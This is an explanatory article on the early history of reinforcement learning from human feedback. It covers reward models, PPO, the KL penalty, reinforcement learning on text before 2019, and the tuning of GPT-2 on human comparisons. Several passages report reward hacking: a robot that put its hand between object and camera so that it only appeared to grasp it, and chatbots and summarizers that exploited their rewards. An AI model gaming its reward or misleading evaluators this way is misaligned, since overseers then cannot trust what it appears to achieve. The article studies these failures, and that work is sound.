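# Pretrained language models as the policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the early results and the role of the base model

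## Background: policies, reward models and pretrained language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily express as a formula. People compare the system's outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well with that second network. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to deep neural networks, which learned to play video games and control simulated robots starting from random behaviour. From 2019, researchers applied it to language models that had already learned to write from large collections of text. OpenAI used this approach to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022. Researchers still argue about how much of the result comes from the feedback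 and how much was already in the language model.

### Text as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, an environment changes in response, and a number called the reward measures how good the result is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. His smallest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, actions that led to reward become more likely, and the policy becomes a sensible rule for when to run the heater.

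Generating text fits the same framework. Suppose the prompt is "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old". This prompt is the first state. The policy's first action is to pick a token (a word or piece of a word), say "People", and the new state is the prompt plus "People". The policy keeps adding tokens until it picks a special token that ends the answer. The finished answer is one episode and gets one score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a reward of 0 at every step before the last and $r(x,y)$ at the last, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer.

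When a language model writes an answer, each new state is just the old text with one more token on the end. Because the environment does so little, many researchers treat the whole answer as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls its set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine. The policy receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. The token-by-token and whole-answer views describe the same training, but the first is handier for explaining the algorithm and the second for writing down the objective.

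A language model needs no conversion to play the part of the policy. It reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is exactly a distribution over actions given a state. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, make the identification explicit. Their language model $\rho$ gives a sequence of tokens the probability

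$$\rho(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_N) = \rho(w_1)\,\rho(w_2 \mid w_1)\,\rho(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)\cdots\rho(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1}),$$

and fixing the first part of the sequence to be the prompt turns this into a policy $\rho(y \mid x)$ for answers. If the model gives "People" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt, then "went" 0.5, then "to" 0.8, the three-token opening has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The model in that paper, GPT-2, had 50,257 tokens to choose from at each step, against the thermostat's two actions.

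### What a base model does with an instruction

The probabilities come from pretraining. A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to raise the average log-probability of each token in a huge text collection given the tokens before it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x^t \mid x^{<t})\right].$$

Wang and colleagues point out that pretraining weights every token equally, whatever the quality of the page it came from. The resulting base model is trained to continue a text in the way typical of its training collection, and this objective does not account for what a user wants.

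A pretrained language model treats an instruction as the beginning of a document. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, might well respond to the moon landing prompt with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. This would be a plausible continuation of a web page that lists writing exercises. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story prompts, also in French. They also asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one.

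Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate a tendency, and they report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. It also does better when a few worked examples precede the instruction, because the most likely continuation of a list of answered questions is another answer. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger model that Meta released in 2024, shows the same tendency. When Lambert prompts it with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then adds the governor of Florida and a jumble of executive orders and calendar facts instead of stopping after the answer.

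Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a pretrained model on good answers that people have written to sample prompts, using the same next-token objective. According to Lambert, the loss usually skips the prompt tokens, so the model learns to write replies and not queries, and the learning rate is usually ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining. SFT works well for getting a model to answer at all, but somebody has to write each answer, and the objective only pushes the model towards the examples. Unlike comparisons between answers, it cannot mark an answer as bad or as slightly worse than another.

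### Comparisons, a reward model and an optimizer

The first step of RLHF is to collect comparisons. The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. One reason to ask for a choice rather than a score is that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* adds that people differ in their values, so their scores are noisy and on different scales.

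Next, a reward model learns to predict the choices. In the language work this is itself a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, instead of next-token probabilities. To connect scores to choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

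$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ leaves $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))})$, which is the sigmoid function $\sigma$ of the difference in scores. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently the weights that minimize

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

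If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference, which scales the gradient for the weights, has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training mostly corrects the comparisons that the model gets wrong. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

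In the last step, the reward model scores answers in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those scores. The early work on language used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed for robotics simulations and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes several small updates before drawing a new batch. The updates raise the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than another network, the value function, had predicted, and lower it for the rest. To keep the policy from changing too much on the evidence of one batch, PPO caps the ratio between a token's new and old probability in the training objective. With the cap at 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10, the objective rewards raising it only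 as far as 0.12 in a good answer and lowering it only as far as 0.08 in a bad one.

The cap makes a large difference, at least in simulated robotics. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the algorithm on seven tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with a cap of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no cap or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. The policies were tiny networks with random starting weights, so the results are weak evidence of how PPO behaves on a language model.

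PPO's cap limits each round of updates, but a thousand small steps can still take a policy a long way from where it began. To measure that distance, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\rho$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of how much more likely each answer has become in log terms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference model splits its choice between two answers 50/50 and the tuned policy splits it 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order matters as well: measured from the 50/50 side, the same pair gives 0.51.

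Ziegler and colleagues subtract a multiple of this log ratio from the reward, and most later work on language did the same. With a multiplier $\beta$, the penalty is $2.3\beta$ for an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The policy can still move away from the reference model, but only where a higher score from the reward model makes up for the penalty.

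### Preferences from a random start

The three steps come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games rather than text. The policy did not receive the built-in reward and learned the goal only from people who watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model was trained with the pairwise loss above, where a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames. The loss also allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time. The reinforcement learning algorithms were older relatives of PPO. All three steps ran at the same time, so the policy kept producing clips, people kept comparing them, and the reward model kept changing while the policy trained on it.

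The policy and the reward model both started from random weights. A quarter of the comparisons for the robotics tasks, and the first 500 for the Atari games, used clips of the untrained policy.

With just 700 comparisons per robotics task, the policies came close to ones trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained on human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, so the ranking of individual games deserves little weight. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a 5,000-label Atari run cost only about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

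In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, a task with no built-in reward, and landed upright each time. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

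Two failures from the same project foreshadowed problems that language models had later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, a policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the policy optimized that part. OpenAI describes another experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it.

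Using the same recipe to teach a network with random weights to write faces two obstacles, neither of which has much to do with the reinforcement learning algorithm. The first is that the earliest comparisons have to contain some information. A robot that moves at random still eventually falls to the left or the right, and the contractors who judged Hopper were told to prefer the clip where it moved further right, so they could compare even random movements. A network with random weights writes strings of unrelated tokens. Nobody can say which of two such strings is closer to an explanation of the moon landing, and the chance of the network producing a good explanation by luck is negligible.

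The reward model has a similar problem. For the robotics tasks, it was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the true rewards it had to approximate were second-degree polynomials of its inputs. A few hundred comparisons are enough to learn a function that simple, but not to also teach a network English, let alone enough about Apollo 11 to tell a true explanation from a false one. Ziegler and colleagues say they built their reward model from a pretrained language model because it has to understand language before it can judge text.

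Starting from a random policy had already caused problems in games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, reports that random exploration guided by preferences covers too few of a game's situations, so the clips look alike and comparing them provides little information. Its solution was to train the policy to imitate human players first, then use preferences to improve it. Pretraining also teaches a language model to imitate human examples, but from a much larger and less selective set.

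## 2015 to 2019: reinforcement learning on text before general pretraining

Researchers trained text generators with reinforcement learning for several years before anyone used GPT-2 as a policy. They worked on translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue, usually with an automatic score as the reward. The networks were small, and each learned a single task. Researchers learned from these projects what reinforcement learning requires of its starting policy, and the KL penalty in RLHF comes from two of them.

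### Why a random policy earns no reward

Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue stories by 24 tokens at a time, about the length of a sentence. With 50,257 tokens to choose from at each step, the number of possible continuations is

$$50{,}257^{24} \approx 10^{113}.$$

A policy that picks tokens uniformly at random has a 1 in $10^{113}$ chance of writing any given sentence. Even if $10^{50}$ different strings were acceptable answers to the same prompt, the chance of writing one of them would still be 1 in $10^{63}$. Earlier systems had the same problem, despite their smaller vocabularies. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) assumes a vocabulary of about $10^4$ words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which gives between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible sentences.

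Such odds are fatal because of how the algorithm learns. Many of these systems used REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, observes the reward, and changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the baseline $b$ estimates the reward the policy usually earns. The baseline has the same role as the value function in PPO.

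The network gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. The update pushes the sampled token's logit up in proportion to $(r-b)(1-p)$, where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline and $p$ is the token's probability. It pushes each other token's logit down in proportion to $(r-b)$ times that token's probability. If a token with probability 0.2 leads to a reward of 0.6 against a baseline of 0.4, its logit gets a push of (0.6 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the logit of another token with probability 0.5 gets a push of −0.10. If every sampled answer earns 0, the baseline is also 0 and the weights never change.

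The usual rewards gave partial credit. BLEU, the standard score for translations, compares the output with a human-written reference translation. For each length from one to four words, it computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the output is too short. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, originally measured recall, the share of the reference that also appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

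In one of Ranzato and colleagues' examples, the reference headline is "second night of violence erupts in north belfast", and their system's headline ends with "attacked in north belfast". The system's headline contains two of the reference's seven pairs of adjacent words, so its ROUGE-2 score is 2/7, or 29 on a 100-point scale. A headline like "riots flare again in Ulster's capital" means much the same as the reference but would score 0.

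Even metrics that give partial credit provide little useful reward to a random policy. For a random 24-token string and a 24-token reference, both using GPT-2's vocabulary, single-sentence BLEU is zero unless the two share at least one sequence of four tokens. The chance of that is about 21 × 21 / 50,257⁴, or 1 in $10^{16}$. ROUGE-2 would reward roughly one string in 5 million. ROUGE-1 would reward about one in 90, but for a single shared word, so the policy would learn to use common words and little else.

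Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE from a random start, but it never converged in a reasonable time, so they report no scores for it. They solved this by first training the network to predict the next word in reference texts. They describe the benefit in terms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. An untrained model's perplexity is close to the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000, while the trained model's was 50. For a ten-word sentence, this raises the chance of sampling the reference exactly from about 1 in $10^{40}$ to 1 in $10^{17}$. An exact match is still extremely unlikely, but the trained model's samples share phrases with the reference, some more than others, and REINFORCE can learn from those differences.

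*STEER* (2023), a paper on rewriting text in other styles, describes this cold-start problem in general terms. Reinforcement learning works well when the initial policy's outputs overlap reasonably with those that earn reward, but works poorly when the reward depends on a task the policy can't do.

There is one partial exception. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, trained headline and caption generators from random weights. Their method samples from a mixture of the policy and the reward,

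$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y,\,y^*)},$$

where $R$ measures how well the output matches the reference $y^*$. At some positions in the sentence the reward gets such a large weight that the reference practically dictates the next word, and at others the policy chooses alone. If the reward had the large weight everywhere, the method would reduce to ordinary supervised training. So the reference text still guides the policy to good sentences, only during reinforcement learning and not before it. The trick is no use when all anyone has is a person's opinion of the finished answer.

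### Optimizing the score

Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to address two weaknesses of next-word training. First, the network always continues correct text during training, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. They called this mismatch exposure bias. Second, the training loss scores one word at a time, whereas BLEU and ROUGE score the whole output.

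Their algorithm, MIXER, shifted gradually from next-word training to REINFORCE. For headlines, the network first spent 20 passes through the data on next-word training. For the next five passes, REINFORCE trained the last two words of each headline while the next-word loss still covered the rest. REINFORCE then took over the last four words, and so on back to the beginning. Combining the two losses without this gradual schedule also failed to get training started.

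With 179,414 pairs of news sentences and headlines, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22. On German-to-English translation of TED talks, it raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. Nobody rated the outputs, however, and training the headline network to maximize ROUGE-2 lowered its BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80. If the network had simply learned to write better headlines, both scores should have risen.

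*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) evaluated reinforcement learning with human ratings as well as BLEU. Google's researchers trained English-to-French networks on next-word prediction until they stopped improving, which took six days on 96 graphics processors, and then spent three days on reinforcement learning with a sentence-level score based on BLEU. For a combination of eight networks, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it. The researchers noted that a sample of 500 could easily miss a small improvement, but they were doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

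In summarization, reinforcement learning raised ROUGE scores but made the summaries less readable. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on 287,113 news articles with reference summaries, then used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE-L. For each article, the network generated one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. The second summary's score served as the baseline. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it, and average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18.

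One of the summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts with two good sentences from the article but ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. The fragments contain words from the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize the broken grammar.

Paulus and colleagues fixed this by keeping the next-word loss during reinforcement learning. The combined objective kept only part of the ROUGE-1 gain, scoring 39.87, but people rated its summaries higher than the supervised model's for both readability (7.04) and relevance (7.45, up from 7.14). Reinforcement learning could therefore improve summaries as people judge them, as long as something kept the policy's output close to normal language.

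Translations can also improve in some respects while their score falls. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports using BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations, as the reward. On Japanese-to-English translation, BLEU dropped from 28.81 to 20.75. But human judges comparing translations across three language pairs found that the tuned systems left out less of the meaning. Their judgments of other aspects of quality were more mixed.

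One remedy for a bad metric is to ask people to rate the output. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) called translation a natural candidate for reinforcement learning from human feedback, since users can give quick, rough ratings. They simulated these ratings by making an automatic score coarse, noisy and skewed, to imitate how people rate, and the system still improved. But people's ratings come without reference texts, so training cannot always include a next-word loss on references, which Paulus and colleagues used to keep the language normal.

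### A frozen copy of the trained network

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, found an anchor that needs no references during reinforcement learning. They objected that in systems like MIXER, supervised training only gives the policy a start, and reinforcement learning is then free to overwrite what it learned. Sequence Tutor keeps a second, frozen copy of the supervised network and penalizes the policy for moving away from it. With $\rho$ for the frozen copy, the objective is to maximize

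$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho).$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the expected reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence, so $c$ plays the same role as the multiplier $\beta$ in RLHF. The idea of penalizing distance from a prior policy came from control theory, but using a trained sequence model as the prior was new.

The first tests were on melodies and molecules. A network trained on 30,000 songs tended to repeat itself, with 63.3% of its notes belonging to an excessive repetition. The researchers wrote a reward from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. After training with this reward and the penalty, the best version of Sequence Tutor reduced excessively repeated notes to 0.02% and raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 5.9% to 73.8%. Listeners clearly preferred its melodies to the original network's.

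For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on the rules alone, with no penalty. The frozen copy of the original network assigned the resulting policy's notes an average log-probability of −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of 0.026, the same as each action would have in a uniform random choice among the 38 possible at each step. The policy had started from the fully trained weights, but that alone did not preserve what the network had learned from the songs.

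The results on molecules were weaker. The share of outputs that were valid molecules rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%, and a measure of how drug-like they were fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The policy also earned reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties to stop this. The KL penalty did little to discourage simple carbon-rich strings because they were already likely under the frozen copy.

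Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to conversation. Their chatbots had been trained on film dialogue and Reddit and chose from 20,000 words at each step. The researchers put more than 40 of them online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They computed rewards from the users' behaviour instead of asking for ratings. The rewarded signals were positive sentiment, long conversations, the number of words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. They did all the reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations and collected no new ones until the final test.

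Without the KL penalty, the policy exploited the reward by asking a question every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People who chatted with the bots rated the standard algorithm without the penalty 2.36 out of 7 for fluency, and the best version with the penalty 3.73. The gap in quality ratings was smaller, at 1.87 against 2.60.

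These ratings are low, and the comparison makes reinforcement learning look better than it was. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues compare the tuned chatbots with the untuned network used as the prior. The tuned chatbots drew more positive reactions from users, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The penalty had stopped reinforcement learning from ruining the chatbot, but the rewards were not good enough to improve it much. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty for GPT-2, and they cite both the 2017 and the 2019 work as the source of their KL constraint.

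### The dispute over translation

By 2019, researchers commonly finished training translation systems with reinforcement learning, and published BLEU scores usually improved. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that the reward might contribute little to these gains.

They start from the fact that REINFORCE learns only from tokens it samples. A trained translation system puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so it mostly samples those. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each update raises the probability of the sampled token, even when a less likely token would be better. The distribution becomes more peaked around the tokens that were already most likely.

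To measure this effect, Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token from 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation system. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. The learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one. REINFORCE moved the correct token to first place if it started second, but not within 100,000 steps if it started third or fourth. From lower ranks, its probability barely changed in a million steps. They conclude that improvement is likely only when the correct token is already among the top two or three. In their real system, when the correct token was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

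The simulation treats each choice in isolation. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so what the policy learns from one sentence can help with another. Choshen and colleagues found more troubling evidence in a full translation system. Training it with a BLEU-based reward raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, but repeating the training with a reward of 1 for every output raised the score almost as much, to 30.72.

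A constant reward contains no information, and its average effect on the logits is zero. Suppose the top token has probability 0.9. Nine times out of ten, the policy samples that token and the update pushes its logit up by 0.1, while one time in ten it samples another token and the update pushes the top token's logit down by 0.9. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but training rarely visits the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts only the small upward pushes happen. This makes the distribution more peaked, which can raise BLEU by itself, and Choshen and colleagues suspected that this accounted for much of the gain.

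Choshen and colleagues also criticized minimum risk training, a popular alternative to REINFORCE. The method samples several translations of the same sentence, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and raises the average reward under the rescaled probabilities. A translation that is worse than the others in its group therefore loses probability even if its reward is positive. They proved that the common version of the method does not maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, the expected reward is highest when a parameter equals 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

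Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In the first, supervised training and reinforcement learning used the same collection of TED talks. In the second, the system had learned to translate from a different collection, WMT15, and reinforcement learning had to adapt it to TED talks. They used BLEU scores in place of human ratings and ran each experiment three times. The table compares their results with those of Choshen and colleagues, who used WMT15 throughout. The "Policy gradient" column gives the best result from REINFORCE and its close variants.

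| Supervised training → reinforcement learning | BLEU at the start | Policy gradient | Minimum risk training | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT15 → WMT15 | 30.31 | 30.73 | not tested | 30.72 |
| TED talks → TED talks | 34.12 | 34.51 | 34.68 | 34.13 |
| WMT15 → TED talks | 20.35 | 24.86 | 27.08 | 20.35 |

When the domain stayed the same, gains were small with every method, so a real reward could add little. When the domain changed, the policy gradient gained 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7, while a constant reward gained nothing. The constant reward had made the distribution more peaked than the real rewards did, so peakedness does not explain these gains. Ordinary supervised training on the TED references reached 29.38. Minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of that improvement from scores alone, without showing the network a reference translation.

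The results also depended on details of the method. Under the change of domain, the plain policy gradient reached 22.62. Subtracting the average reward, which made poor translations lose probability instead of gaining a little less, raised this to 24.53. Choshen and colleagues had found that subtracting a constant baseline stopped their system from learning, and had taken this as another sign that the reward was not causing the improvements. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling unlikely tokens more often moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

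Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply answers the broad claim that rewards do not matter, but not the claim about starting points. They say that all their methods would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a nonzero reward. However, the system with the lowest starting BLEU score gained the most, because it could already translate German and the reward gave it new information about which translations to prefer. The system that had already learned from the same data had little left to learn. In 2025, researchers again reported puzzling gains from uninformative rewards, this time with much larger language models.

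### From task examples to general pretraining

Most of these systems were first trained with supervised learning on examples of the same task that reinforcement learning would work on. Google used 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. The chatbots had the broadest supervised training, but it covered only conversations. Each new task needed a new dataset of good answers before reinforcement learning could begin.

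General pretraining removed that requirement. Ziegler and colleagues recount that fine-tuning one pretrained model for many tasks often worked substantially better than training from scratch on each task's data. By 2019, GPT-2 could do some tasks reasonably well with no further training. A policy that starts from such a model writes fluent text on almost any subject, so people can compare its outputs even for a task with no reference answers.

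A general language model is a less focused starting point than a translation system, though. A translation system's samples are all attempts at a translation, and reinforcement learning has to choose among them. A general model may continue an instruction instead of following it, so the behaviour people want can be a small part of its output. The reasoning in the translation dispute suggests that reinforcement learning should work best with a general model on tasks where its samples already include the wanted output fairly often.

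## 2019: GPT-2 becomes the policy

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported using GPT-2 in place of these small, single-task networks. They tuned it on people's comparisons for four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. The two fiction tasks needed only about 5,000 comparisons each. In summarization, GPT-2 learned from 60,000 comparisons to copy sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred the copies to human-written summaries.

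### Why the researchers turned to language

By 2019, learning from human preferences had worked with modern deep networks only in fairly simple simulations. People explain complicated goals and values to each other mostly in words. Ziegler and colleagues argue that an AI system needs language too, both to learn such goals and to report back so that people can judge its work more accurately. The recent success of pretraining made this look practical. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

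Two proposals for supervising stronger AI systems also depended on models that could hold a discussion. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person judges which made the better case. In amplification, a person works on a hard question with AI assistants that answer smaller parts of it, and an AI system then learns from the combined result. Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to be ready for the full version of either proposal, and saw preference tuning as a step toward them.

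They also had practical reasons. Supervised training does not correct the mistakes a policy makes when it continues its own text, and BLEU and ROUGE had turned out to be unreliable rewards. The goal of a conversation is hard even to define without a person taking part.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, also worked on the GPT-2 experiments. In an interview with TIME, he called RLHF "a very early and natural step" in his thinking about how to align AI systems. He had hoped to have a language version by mid-2018. In 2017 he and Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, built a prototype on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

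Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI researchers started in 2021, recorded a conversation among its founders in which one says the whole reason for building larger language models was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". This is a recollection from years later, and another founder immediately adds that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, which is a different reason. But the first founder's claim fits with the failed prototype, because the researchers had a method for learning from preferences in 2017 and lacked a language model good enough to use it on.

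### From GPT-2 to a tuned policy

The team used three copies of the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). One became the policy $\pi$, which PPO trained. The second was frozen and served as the reference model $\rho$. The third, with its last layer replaced, became the reward model.

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained GPT-2 further for the fiction tasks on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, using the ordinary next-token objective. For all tasks, they divided its logits by a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. They used 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for the other tasks. At 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The starting policy and the reference model both included this change, so even the "untuned" model produced likely tokens somewhat more often than the original GPT-2.

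Labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw a prompt with four possible outputs and picked the best. Reading a long post takes time, so it makes sense to get more than one comparison out of each reading. The reward model's loss extends the pairwise loss to four options:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

where $y_b$ is the output that the labeller picked. If the reward model gives the four outputs scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the labeller picks the first, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. A reward model that gave all four the same score would have a loss of log 4, or 1.39. The reward model went through the labels only once, to avoid memorizing them. The team then rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the untuned model's outputs.

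PPO trained the policy for 2 million episodes to maximize the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

For summarization, $\beta$ was fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. Because of the rescaling, an increase of one standard deviation in the reward offsets the penalty for a log ratio of 10 nats on the news task and 33 nats on the Reddit task.

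With a fixed $\beta$, two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which makes them hard to compare. For the fiction tasks, the team therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let $\beta$ adjust itself:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

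Suppose the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the divergence stays at 15 nats, $\beta$ doubles after 35 such updates. When the divergence is below the target, $\beta$ falls, which lets the policy move further from the original model.

The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, which means that a typical token in the tuned policy's text was about 1.5 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model. Multiplied over 24 tokens, this made a typical continuation $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely.

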